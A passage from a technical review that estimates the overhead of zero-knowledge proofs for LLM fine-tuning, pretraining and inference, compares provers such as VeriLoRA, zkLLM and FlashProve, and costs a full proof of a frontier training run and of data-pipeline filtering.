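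The published protocol seems to have two gaps. Liao and colleagues don't list a check that the weights in a row add up to 1, and without one a dishonest prover could subtract the wrong amount and scale the whole row up or down. They also don't describe a proof for layer normalisation, which is used in every layer and requires a square root and a division. Their security analysis doesn't mention either issue, though their code may handle both.

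One 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPU took between 122 seconds (for a model with 3 billion parameters) and 249 seconds (for 13 billion) to prove a training step on a single example. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues first described these as commitments to intermediate values, which the prover would have to repeat at every step. The developers have since said that they are commitments to the model's weights, which the prover makes only once. The commitments for LLaMA-2 7B took 232 seconds, or about a quarter of a second per step when spread over 1,000 steps.

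The developers report a thousandfold overhead, but their timings suggest less. The 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds per step without a proof and 122 seconds with one, which is only 137 times as long. But 0.89 seconds is slow for a model of that size. A LoRA step for LLaMA-2 7B on 2,048 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an A100 could do in 0.2 seconds at peak speed and perhaps 0.5 seconds in practice. Xia and colleagues needed 253 seconds to prove a step with this model and length, an overhead of about 500 to 1,300 times. At that speed, proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 such examples would take one A100 about 29 days.

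Even then, the result would not be a complete proof of training. VeriLoRA produces a separate proof for each step, so the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. Liao and colleagues also do not describe a check that each batch comes from a dataset the prover committed to beforehand.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes VFT, a system in which each step's proof shows that the batch belongs to the dataset behind a published Merkle root. The verifier can either recompute the choice of examples from a public random seed or accept a proof that keeps the choice hidden. VFT then recursively merges the proofs of all the steps into one.

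VFT also proves a more realistic update rule than VeriLoRA, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each trainable weight. Most language model developers use an optimiser such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and divides the first average by the square root of the second. VFT's prover commits to both averages at every step and takes the reciprocal square root from a lookup table.

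The reported proving time is 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, with 2,048 tokens and ranks of 8 and 16. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so an overhead multiple can't be calculated. They list the hardware as two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs, so a step takes between 34 and 125 GPU-seconds. VeriLoRA's 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model is two to seven times as much, but the whole difference would be explained if the model of unreported size were two to seven times smaller than VeriLoRA's.

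The proof also may not cover the whole fine-tuning step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that the number of constraints grows with the number of trainable parameters, plus a term for attention. The estimate has no term for multiplying by the original weights, which is most of the arithmetic in a LoRA step, so either the estimate or the proof leaves this work out.

The verifier also accepts any update within a set tolerance of the correct one, to allow for rounding and approximated functions. An honest prover's errors should point in random directions and mostly cancel, but a dishonest prover could push a weight the same way at every step, so the possible deviation grows with the number of steps. Even with an honest prover, the approximations raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

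### Where the proving time goes

VeriLoRA is one of the six provers that Xia and colleagues measured. They used a fixed version of each prover's code, added timers where necessary, and sorted the time into categories such as witness generation, lookups, and commitment openings. For most settings, they took the median of three timed runs after a warm-up run. One of them, Wang, also worked on VeriLoRA, so the measurements of that system are not fully independent.

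The table gives their results for one LoRA step on an 80-gigabyte A100.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proving time per token | Checking time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 64 | 38 s | 0.59 s | 12 s | 14 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 512 | 76 s | 0.15 s | 18 s | 19 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 2,048 | 253 s | 0.12 s | 40 s | 40 GB |
| 13 billion parameters | 64 | 45 s | 0.70 s | 13 s | 21 GB |
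| 13 billion parameters | 512 | 95 s | 0.19 s | 20 s | 27 GB |
| 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 327 s | 0.16 s | 47 s | 56 GB |

Xia and colleagues' proving times are in line with those of Liao and colleagues, who do not give the length of their training example. But checking a proof took Xia and colleagues 12 seconds even for 64 tokens, whereas Liao and colleagues report 2.2 seconds for LLaMA-2 7B.

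Opening the commitments to the original weights took about 11.5 seconds for the smaller model, regardless of the number of tokens. This advantage of fixed weights matters mainly for short texts. These openings made up 30% of the proving time at 64 tokens but less than 5% at 2,048 tokens, because the time to open the commitments to intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds. Almost all of the proving time then came from the values the model computes for each token. Attention adds to this because it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores.

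Lookups took 27% to 39% of VeriLoRA's proving time, and some of that looks avoidable. VeriLoRA uses lookups to prove that one matrix is the transpose of another, although transposing only swaps the row and column labels. It also uses them to multiply matrices entry by entry, which zkDL does with sumcheck alone.

VeriLoRA's timings may cover only one layer of the model, which casts doubt on its reported overhead. In Xia and colleagues' test of zkLLM, a prover for forward passes, openings took about 12 seconds for a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. VeriLoRA uses the same type of commitment on the same elliptic curve, yet its weight openings reportedly took 11.5 seconds for all 32 layers. VeriLoRA may instead be about 30 times more efficient at openings, but single-layer timings would also explain its baseline of 23 milliseconds, which is implausibly short for the whole model but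 reasonable for one layer.

If so, proving a full step would take more than two hours, and the overhead would be more than 10,000-fold. But Liao and colleagues describe their memory figures as totals across all layers, which suggests that their prover runs through the whole model. Neither paper gives enough detail to settle the question, so a thousandfold overhead for VeriLoRA is the optimistic estimate.

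### Forward passes

Forward passes account for about a third of the arithmetic in pretraining, and many more groups are working on proving them. One reason is that a company selling access to a large model could save money by secretly answering with a smaller one. A proof would show customers that the answer came from the model they paid for.

zkLLM was the first of these provers to reach models of this size, in 2024. It proved a forward pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds, for 2,048 tokens on one A100. The next few systems worked with much smaller models and ran on CPUs. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved a forward pass of GPT-2, a model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters, in less than 25 seconds. According to Liao and colleagues, that was at least 185 times faster than earlier work.

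DeepProve and zkAgent, both from 2026, prove an entire generated text at once, so their speeds are a useful guide to the cost of proving training. DeepProve's developers report 64 tokens per minute for a 270-million-parameter model on a 24-core CPU server. Xia and colleagues measured 57 tokens per minute on a similar machine, one of the few times a second team has checked such a figure. Xia's team could not get DeepProve to run a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration.

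In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable announced a much faster prover for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the company's technical post, which reports 53 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 GPU for a text of 16,000 tokens. If that rate covers the whole proof, proving the text takes about five minutes. The proofs are 4 to 8 MB, and checking one takes less than a second on a CPU.

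Attestable calls these "alpha results". The post does not name the proof system or give the settings that determine how hard it is to forge a proof, so outsiders cannot check the company's claim of 100-bit security. It also omits the total proving time and the memory required. When noze wrote about the announcement on August 12, no public software was available to repeat the test.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prover whose developers include researchers from EPFL and MIT. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.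 Unlike Attestable, Anthropic has released its code and a technical report, so others can test the claim.

If FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second and is 70 to 95 times slower than the plain computation, the plain computation runs at about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. That would use around a third of the H100's peak speed, which is normal for a well-optimised model, so the low multiple doesn't come from a slow baseline.

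The last column of the table gives the proving time divided by the FLOP in the plain computation, counting 2 FLOP per token for each parameter in use. A picosecond is a thousandth of a nanosecond.

| Prover | Year | Model | Hardware | Time per token | Time per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 1 A100 | 0.39 s | 15 ps |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.68 s | 2,700 ps |
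| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.34 s | 1,400 ps |
| zkAgent | 2026 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 s | 1,200 ps |
| Attestable | 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 1 H100 | 0.019 s | 0.3 ps |
| FlashProve | 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 H100 | 0.009 s | 0.3 ps |

Proving time per FLOP fell about fiftyfold in the two years between zkLLM and the two newest systems. An H100 is roughly two to three times as fast as an A100, so most of the improvement must come from better proof systems and software. For comparison, zkDL's proving time for its small network was about 200 picoseconds per FLOP on an A100.

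The improvement probably comes partly from the number format. Attestable converts the inputs of every matrix product to 8-bit integers. The sum of 16,384 products of such integers is at most about 264 million, which fits in a 31-bit field without rounding. The GPU's matrix circuits can therefore compute the exact values that the proof needs, and the prover avoids most of the constraints for rounding. Many models still answer well after this conversion. Training is more sensitive because gradients vary much more in size, and Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether proof-friendly formats would preserve accuracy during training.

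Regulators also can't rely on proofs of forward passes to learn how much computation a model takes. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture but picks weights that make most of the computation trivial. The provider can then run a much smaller model and still produce a valid proof, because the proof shows only that the committed weights produce the answer.

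### Faster software and hardware

Xia and colleagues tried to speed up zkLLM's prover with four software changes, such as keeping data on the GPU instead of moving it to disk and using a different algorithm for the elliptic-curve work. Some changes saved a second or two and others added as much, so the time to prove one layer fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also found that the public code does not tie the proof to the model's weights. When they altered only the weights, the proof still passed. Their zkLLM timings are therefore for a proof that doesn't establish which model produced the answer.

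They also reviewed twenty designs for running provers on faster hardware. Several run on chips that AI developers already own. TensorZKP, for example, builds field arithmetic out of the low-precision matrix products that GPUs compute quickly, with a reported 36-fold speed-up over ordinary GPU code. MORPH, a similar design, runs on Google's AI chips.

Chips built for proving have the largest reported speed-ups, but these are usually measured against a CPU. zkPHIRE has a reported speed-up of almost 1,500 times over a CPU, but only 12 times over the best earlier design with the same chip area. In another case, a reconfigurable chip programmed to produce hash-based commitments made them up to 264 times faster, but made a complete proof that used them only 3.85 times faster.

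VeriLoRA has the same problem. If lookups take 39% of the proving time, a chip that did them instantly would make the whole proof only 1.6 times faster. None of the twenty designs focuses on lookups, and only one speeds up witness generation. Nine mainly speed up two operations that matter most in older proof systems.

Only three of the designs had been tried on machine learning, all on image-recognition networks. The largest general test had about a billion constraints, while a forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens needs on the order of 10¹³ multiplications. The speed-ups may not hold at that size, where memory is often the limit.

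Custom chips are also a risky investment, because proof systems are changing quickly. Within a few years, many designers have moved to smaller fields, and from elliptic curves to hashing. A chip built for the older methods could be obsolete before it reaches the market. Reusing AI chips avoids this risk, though a GPU cannot train models while it is working on proofs.

### What pretraining adds

Pretraining changes every weight, so the prover also has to cover the weight gradients that LoRA mostly skips. This raises the arithmetic from about 4 to 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The extra operations are matrix products like those in the rest of the step, and sumcheck can handle them the same way.

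The optimiser's state is much larger in pretraining than in LoRA fine-tuning. With a rank of 8 on one matrix per layer, LoRA has about 2 million trainable weights in LLaMA-2 7B, and AdamW keeps 4 million running averages for them. In pretraining, it would keep more than 13 billion. Each trainable weight also needs a division, a square root and several rounding operations at every step. If these take a few lookups per weight, a pretraining step needs around 20 billion lookups, about as many as VeriLoRA's method needs for the softmax operations on a single text of 2,048 tokens.

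After each update, the prover also has to commit to the new weights and the new averages. At VeriLoRA's speed, committing to the 7 billion weights takes 232 seconds, so committing to all three sets of numbers would take almost 12 minutes. That is nearly three times the 253 seconds VeriLoRA takes to prove a step on one text. But a pretraining batch contains thousands of texts and needs only one set of commitments. Proofs for 1,000 texts would take about 70 hours, so another 12 minutes would be negligible. The commitments are therefore a serious obstacle only for small batches. To use one set of commitments for the whole batch, the prover must show that every text went through the same weights and that the update used the sum of all their gradients.

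Precision is a less obvious problem. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* recommends storing numbers with 12 to 16 binary digits after the point. With 16 digits, adjacent numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so an AdamW update of 5 × 10⁻⁶ rounds to zero. Updates this small are common late in pretraining, when developers reduce the learning rate. The paper suggests that larger models may need 20 digits, which makes the numbers longer and adds computation to the range checks and lookups. Ordinary mixed-precision training avoids the problem by keeping a 32-bit floating-point copy of each weight, but this brings back the rounding rules that take so much computation to prove.

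## What proving every step of a frontier run would cost

The compute needed for a full proof is the training run's compute multiplied by the prover's overhead. Both numbers are uncertain for frontier models, because model developers rarely publish their compute and the overheads of provers for large models range from under 100 to more than 10,000, depending on the prover and on what its developers timed.

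### How much compute a frontier run uses

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The best-documented large run is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs to train the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and reaches about 40% of that in a large run. At that rate, the training takes about 27 million H100-hours, or 68 days on all 16,384 GPUs.

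Most figures for later runs are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 13 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Such estimates can be imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on a company comment about the cost of training, ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

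Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a higher New York Times count for a newer model, nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If the largest runs had kept that pace after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

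A model can be at the frontier without being the largest. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. At the same overhead, a proof for a Claude model that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore cost at most about 2.6 times as much as a proof for Llama 3.1 405B.

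### Where the 500,000-fold estimate comes from

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that zero-knowledge proofs take 500,000 times as much compute as the computation alone. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and give the calculation in a footnote. The paper is about how rival states could check each other's AI development, and the estimate is part of the case for relying on other methods, such as monitoring devices and whistleblowers.

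The calculation starts from zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100. Baker and colleagues count this as one token per 803 seconds because they reason that zkLLM already uses most of the GPU's memory and parallel capacity, so it could not prove several passes at once. Ordinary software generates 668 tokens per second with the same model on the same type of GPU, or about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds, which they round to 500,000.

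But the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, as Xia and colleagues note in their table of published costs. zkLLM therefore proved about 2.6 tokens per second, and ordinary generation was about 260 times as fast.

That figure is too low for training, which processes whole texts at once. When a model generates text token by token, the GPU spends much of its time loading weights from memory. For 2,048 tokens and 13 billion parameters, a forward pass takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an A100 running at half its peak speed would finish in 0.34 seconds. Dividing the proving time of 803 seconds by 0.34 seconds gives an overhead of about 2,400 times.

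The published estimate is about 200 times too high for a forward pass. A 2,400-fold overhead is still far too high for routine use, so the correction doesn't undermine Baker and colleagues' choice of other methods. The true overhead may also be higher. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked version of zkLLM's code on a 7-billion-parameter model and needed 47.8 seconds per layer for 2,048 tokens. All 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes, almost twice the published time for a model nearly twice as large. Their GPU was a slower version of the A100, and they don't regard the comparison as a matched replication.

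### From one fine-tuning step to Llama 3.1 405B

zkLLM proves only forward passes. VeriLoRA also proves the backward pass and the update, which makes it the better starting point for training. Xia and colleagues needed 327 seconds on an A100 to prove one of its fine-tuning steps, for a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 2,048 tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters. If proving time grows in proportion, proving each 2,048-token text would take 10,200 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Llama's training data would fill 7.6 billion such texts, so proving all of them would take about 22 billion A100-hours, or about 2.5 million years on a single A100.

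Liao and colleagues report a shorter time, 249 seconds, for their slowest 13-billion-parameter model. If their text was also 2,048 tokens long, the full proof would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ A100-hours. Training the model on A100s at 40% of peak speed would take about 8.5 × 10⁷ A100-hours. The proof would therefore take about 190 times as many A100-hours as the training at Liao and colleagues' proving speed, and about 250 times as many at Xia and colleagues'.

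These ratios leave out the gradients of the original weights, which VeriLoRA's prover skips. Those gradients make up about a third of the arithmetic in a pretraining step. Adding them in proportion to their share of the arithmetic raises the total from 2.2 × 10¹⁰ to 3.2 × 10¹⁰ A100-hours, or about 380 times the training time.

Text length also matters, because of attention. Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of Llama's pretraining. A quadratic curve through Xia and colleagues' timings for 64, 512 and 2,048 tokens gives about 2,200 seconds for 8,192 tokens. That is two-thirds more time per token than at 2,048, and would raise the overhead to around 640.

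However, proving time probably grows more slowly than the number of parameters. In sumcheck, the prover's work on a matrix product depends on the number of entries in the matrices, which grows more slowly than the number of operations needed to multiply them. Llama has 126 layers, compared with 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and its layers are 3.2 times as wide. It therefore produces about 10 times as many intermediate values per token, but has 31 times as many parameters. If proving time is proportional to the number of intermediate values, proving a text of 2,048 tokens takes 55 minutes instead of 2.8 hours, and the overhead falls to about 80, or 140 with the longer sequences.

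This extrapolation assumes that VeriLoRA's timings cover the whole model, but they may cover only one layer. Another sign of this is that opening the commitments to the original weights took Xia and colleagues only 8% longer for the 13-billion-parameter model (12.4 seconds) than for the 7-billion-parameter one (11.5 seconds). The larger model has 25% more layers and bigger weight matrices, so opening the commitments for every layer should take at least 25% longer unless the prover merges the openings. If the timings are for one of the larger model's 40 layers, every overhead in this extrapolation is 40 times higher, and the estimate of 380 becomes about 15,000.

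### What the extrapolation leaves out

VeriLoRA's proofs are separate, so a verifier would have to check all 7.6 billion of them. Xia and colleagues measured a checking time of 47 seconds per proof for the 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, checking them all would take 99 million A100-hours, more than the 85 million needed to train Llama again, and proofs for the larger model would presumably take longer to check. A usable system would have to merge the proofs recursively, as Kaizen does. Merging adds to the prover's work, but nobody has measured how much for a model of this size.

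Memory is another problem. Proving the step with the 13-billion-parameter model used up to 56 gigabytes, even though the prover handles the layers one at a time. With layers 3.2 times as wide, the peak would be about 180 gigabytes, more than twice the capacity of the largest A100. The prover would have to divide each layer between several GPUs or keep moving data in and out of GPU memory, and either would slow it down.

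The extrapolation also assumes fixed-point arithmetic, but Meta trained the model in 16-bit floating point. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures for proving floating-point arithmetic exactly, each FLOP takes 45 microseconds to prove. An H100 in a training run performs about 400 trillion FLOPs per second, so a full proof would take about 18 billion times as long as the run. Even if provers became a thousand times faster, it would take 18 million times as long. Every estimate of an affordable proof therefore assumes that the developer trains in a format that suits the proof, or that the verifier accepts an approximation.

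After pretraining, developers now also spend a large amount of compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. A proof of this stage would have to cover the generated text and the program that scored it. That program may be another large model, or it may run code written by the model being trained. A prover built for matrix products is badly suited to proving that arbitrary code ran correctly.

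### New commitments at every step

Committing to the new weights after every update adds very little to the time needed for a full proof of a run this large. VeriLoRA takes 304 seconds to commit to the weights of LLaMA-2 13B. At the same rate per weight, Llama 3.1 405B would take 9,500 seconds. Including the optimiser's two running averages for each weight would bring each commitment to 7.9 hours on one A100.

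Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step, or about 7,800 texts of 2,048 tokens. At 2.8 hours per text, proving a step of that size takes about 22,000 A100-hours. The commitments add 0.04% to that, and would add 1% only if the batch had fewer than about 280 texts. If each text takes only 55 minutes to prove, the commitments add 0.1% for the full batch.

This assumes that the 304 seconds were spent on the weights and not on intermediate values, as Liao and colleagues first wrote. If they were spent on intermediate values, their share of the proving time would not shrink with larger batches, and adding them to the 327 seconds would almost double the total. The later description fits Xia and colleagues' measurements better. Their proving times include any commitments made during a step, but the whole step took 253 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, for which Liao and colleagues report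 232 seconds of commitments. Lookups and openings alone took more than half of those 253 seconds.

Meta's run had about a million steps, and committing to the weights and averages at every step would take 8 to 9 million A100-hours. That is a tiny fraction of the time a full proof would take, but about a tenth of the training time. This matters for a developer who commits to every step but proves only a few. Hash-based commitments or less frequent ones could reduce this time.

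### Measured provers compared

The table lists the provers for which an overhead can be calculated, plus VFT, which is included for its proving time. The first six rows cover training or fine-tuning steps, and the last four cover forward passes. Most of the overheads are estimates based on the FLOP count of the plain computation and a realistic hardware speed.

| Prover | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | Overhead multiple |
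|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' prover | 1,024 | 1 CPU thread | 16 s per step, with data checks | about 4,200 |
| zkDL | 10 million | 1 A100 | 0.84 s per step of 64 images | 800–4,000 |
| Kaizen | 10 million | CPUs | 900 s per step of 16 images | 6,000–60,000 |
| VeriLoRA | 7 billion | 1 A100 | 253 s per step of 2,048 tokens | 500–1,300, or over 10,000 if for one layer |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | 1 A100 | 327 s per step of 2,048 tokens | 400–1,000, or over 15,000 if for one layer |
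| VFT | not reported | 2–4 GPUs | 17–31 s per step of 2,048 tokens | unknown |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 1 A100 | 803 s per pass of 2,048 tokens | about 2,400 |
| DeepProve | 124–270 million | CPU servers | 0.3–0.9 s per token | 24–1,000 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 1 H100 | 0.019 s per token | about 150 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion in use) | 1 H100 | 0.009 s per token | 70–95 |

Overheads for training have not risen with model size. Kaizen has one of the highest overhead ranges, but it proves training for a network of only 10 million parameters. Larger models keep a GPU busier and do more arithmetic per intermediate value, both of which help the prover. The lowest overheads are all for forward passes, where the weights stay fixed and 8-bit integers are often enough.

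DeepProve's range comes from its developers and spans a factor of 40, depending on the baseline. Attestable's figure compares the 53 tokens per second that noze quotes with the speed of an H100 processing the text at half its peak 16-bit speed. An H100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the overhead against an 8-bit baseline would be about 300.

Proving times can also vary for reasons unrelated to the proof system. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a prover for transformer models took 40.9 seconds on average to prove one block of a model, but an earlier run took 81 seconds to produce an identical proof. The two runs used different drivers and the machine was in a different state, and no experiment separated these causes. A twofold difference between systems in the table is therefore weak evidence that one proof system is faster than another.

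That prover takes about 450 times as long as recomputing the block, which takes 0.09 seconds in the same fixed-point arithmetic. The ratio would probably be higher against ordinary floating-point software. Checking the proof takes 0.21 seconds, including reading and hashing the files. That is more than twice as long as recomputing the block, so a verifier who already has the weights and the input would save time by recomputing it instead.

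### Chips, dollars and other training runs

The next table applies several of these overheads to a full proof of Llama 3.1 405B's training. It starts from 27 million H100-hours at $2 each, so training without a proof costs about $53 million. The price is the one Baker and colleagues use, and it comes from sources published in 2023 and 2024. The last column gives how many runs the size of Grok 4 the same chips could complete in the same time.

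| Overhead multiple | Where it comes from | H100s to finish in a year | Cost | Grok 4-sized runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | FlashProve, if it worked as well for training | 240,000 | $4 billion | 6 |
| 400 | VeriLoRA, if its timings cover the whole model | 1.2 million | $21 billion | 30 |
| 2,400 | zkLLM, if training had the same overhead | 7.3 million | $130 billion | 180 |
| 15,000 | VeriLoRA, if its timings cover one layer | 46 million | $800 billion | 1,100 |
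| 500,000 | Baker and colleagues' uncorrected estimate | 1.5 billion | $27 trillion | 38,000 |

The largest data center in Epoch AI's records, in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion to build. It could train Llama 3.1 405B in 38 hours. Proving the run there would take about four months at an overhead of 80 times, 21 months at 400 times, and more than ten years at 2,400 times.

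For a run the size of Grok 4, all the costs are 13 times higher. Even at an overhead of 80, the proof would cost about $56 billion and occupy the New Carlisle site for four and a half years. The dollar amounts in the lower rows only indicate scale, since nobody could rent 46 million H100s at $2 an hour.

The figures for zkLLM and VeriLoRA may also be too low for H100s, because both systems were tested on A100s. An H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices about three times as fast as an A100, but its general integer units are less than twice as fast. Provers that rely on the integer units speed up less than training does, so their overhead could roughly double.

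Once the commitments exist, the proofs of different texts and steps are largely independent, so a developer could finish sooner by spreading the work over many chips. This would not lower the total cost, but using a sampled proof instead would.

### Are provers catching up?

Proving time per FLOP fell about fiftyfold between zkLLM in 2024 and the two fastest provers of 2026. Frontier training compute grows about 25-fold in two years at Epoch AI's rate, so proving the forward passes of the largest run would take about half as many GPU-hours in 2026 as in 2024. But the 2026 GPU-hours are on H100s, which are more expensive than the A100s used in 2024, so the total cost has probably changed little.

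A developer might care more about the overhead multiple, which is the cost of the proof divided by the training budget. This multiple doesn't depend on how large frontier runs become. It fell from about 2,400 for zkLLM to about 80 for FlashProve, a factor of 30 in two years. If that rate continued, a proof would cost as much as the computation in less than three years, and a tenth as much in about four.

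Such a projection is doubtful because it rests on two provers for two different kinds of model. Part of the improvement probably came from changes that developers can make only once, such as moving to 8-bit integers and using the GPU's matrix circuits. The projection also covers only forward passes. VeriLoRA, the main evidence on proving the training of large models, dates from 2025, and no one has yet shown that the faster provers' number formats can handle gradients.

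There is no theoretical reason why the overhead must stay above 1. After training, the developer already has the result of every matrix product, and sumcheck lets the prover confirm those results with less arithmetic than it took to compute them. The prover must still account for the intermediate values. By a rough count, a forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 tokens performs about 5,000 FLOP for each intermediate value. In the time an H100 takes to perform 5,000 FLOP in a training run, its integer units can execute about 200 instructions. To match the speed of training, a prover running on those units could therefore use at most about 200 instructions per value.

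Elliptic-curve commitments like VeriLoRA's are well above that limit, since adding two points on the curve takes more than a thousand instructions. Hash-based commitments over small fields might come close, especially if the matrix circuits do part of the computation. The lookups and range checks would also have to fit within the limit.

Growth in frontier compute may also slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs and expects that developers may stop lengthening them around 2027, though they could use more chips instead. Slower growth would reduce the absolute size of future proofs, but not their overhead relative to training.

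## Proving only the data pipeline

A full proof of a frontier run would cost billions of dollars because it covers gradient descent, which accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. A developer could instead prove only what happened to the data before training. It would commit to the raw documents, prove that a declared filter turned them into the training corpus, and commit to that corpus. The cost depends on the size of the corpus and the complexity of the filter, not on the size of the model. With a simple filter, it is a small fraction of the cost of training, but the verifier doesn't learn which data the model was trained on, as it would from a full proof.

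### What a developer can prove at each stage

Balan and colleagues divide an AI pipeline into six stages: raw data, extraction and analysis, training, evaluation, use, and the removal of data from a finished model. Each stage would have its own proof, and the verifier would also check that each stage's inputs are the previous stage's outputs. When they published this framework in March 2025, nobody had built the complete chain. They noted that existing pipelines were not fully verifiable at the extraction stage, where developers filter and convert the data.

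A developer can prove that a document is in the raw corpus and has a valid signature. Some cameras and image editors sign files under C2PA, an industry standard for recording who made a file and how. A C2PA record can also state whether the creator allows AI training. Cropping a photo invalidates the camera's signature. The editing software can sign the new version, but the verifier then has to trust that software. Most text on the web has no signature, so a commitment to it shows only what the developer claims to have collected.

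If the leaves of the Merkle tree are sorted by hash, a developer can also prove that a document is absent by showing two neighbouring leaves whose hashes lie on either side of the document's hash. This rules out only exact copies, because changing a single comma in a document changes its hash.

The next stage is the filter. To show that the training corpus contains nothing on, say, engineering pathogens, the developer only has to prove that every document in it passes the filter. The proof must also cover the rejected documents if the developer wants to show that the filter removed nothing else, and these may far outnumber the documents kept.

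Proving that duplicates were removed takes a different kind of proof, because it involves comparing documents with each other. The prover can sort the document hashes and show that no two neighbours are equal, but it must also show that the sorted list contains the same hashes as the original. The verifier picks a random number r, and for each list the prover subtracts every hash from r and multiplies the results. For the hashes 3, 1 and 2 and r = 10, the product is 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 in any order. If the sorted list had a 4 in place of the 3, the product would be 6 × 9 × 8 = 432. In a large field, two lists with different contents almost never give the same product.

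The developer then converts the text into tokens. A proof can show that the tokens spell out the original text, mainly by looking up each token in a vocabulary table. Proving that the tokeniser would have split the text that way takes more work, but a different split wouldn't add or remove any text.

Finally, the developer shuffles the corpus, usually with a random seed, and divides it into batches. If the developer commits to the seed before training, it can later prove which documents belong in any batch. The product check can also show that the planned order includes every document in the corpus exactly once.

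### Hashing 15 trillion tokens

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, takes up 60 TB at 4 bytes per token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a network card that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function, at about 10 GB per second on 16 processor cores. The card would hash the whole corpus in 100 minutes, or 27 core-hours.

The developer can publish the resulting Merkle root without proving anything. Proving something about all the hidden documents, such as that they pass a filter, takes a lot of computation. The proof has to include the hashing, because otherwise the developer could commit to one set of documents and run the filter on another.

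SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so the corpus has about 9.4 × 10¹¹ blocks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each block takes about 7,500 constraints. SHA-256 needs so many because it rearranges individual bits, which is awkward to express in field arithmetic. The whole corpus takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ constraints. At their assumed speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, the proof takes about 2 million GPU-hours, or 7% of the 27 million H100-hours needed to train the model. On 16,384 GPUs, it would take five days.

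A proof-friendly hash such as Poseidon uses only field additions and multiplications, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put it at about 75 constraints per call. If each call hashes 16 tokens, as many as a SHA-256 block holds, the proof takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the training time. With 8 tokens per call, it would take twice as long.

Cryptographers have studied Poseidon for a much shorter time than SHA-256, and the prover can't always choose the hash function. If a data supplier has already signed a SHA-256 hash of a file, the proof has to recompute that hash to use the signature. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use both functions in their design, with SHA-256 only for data that an outside device hashes in transit over the network.

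Both estimates assume that each leaf of the Merkle tree is a whole document. A tree with a separate leaf for every token would need more than 30 times as many hashes.

### When the filter is a neural network

At a million constraints per second, each constraint per token adds about 4,200 GPU-hours to a proof covering the whole corpus. A filter that looks up each word in a list and adds up a score might need around 100 constraints per token, or about 400,000 GPU-hours, which is already 20 times as much as the proof-friendly hashing needs.

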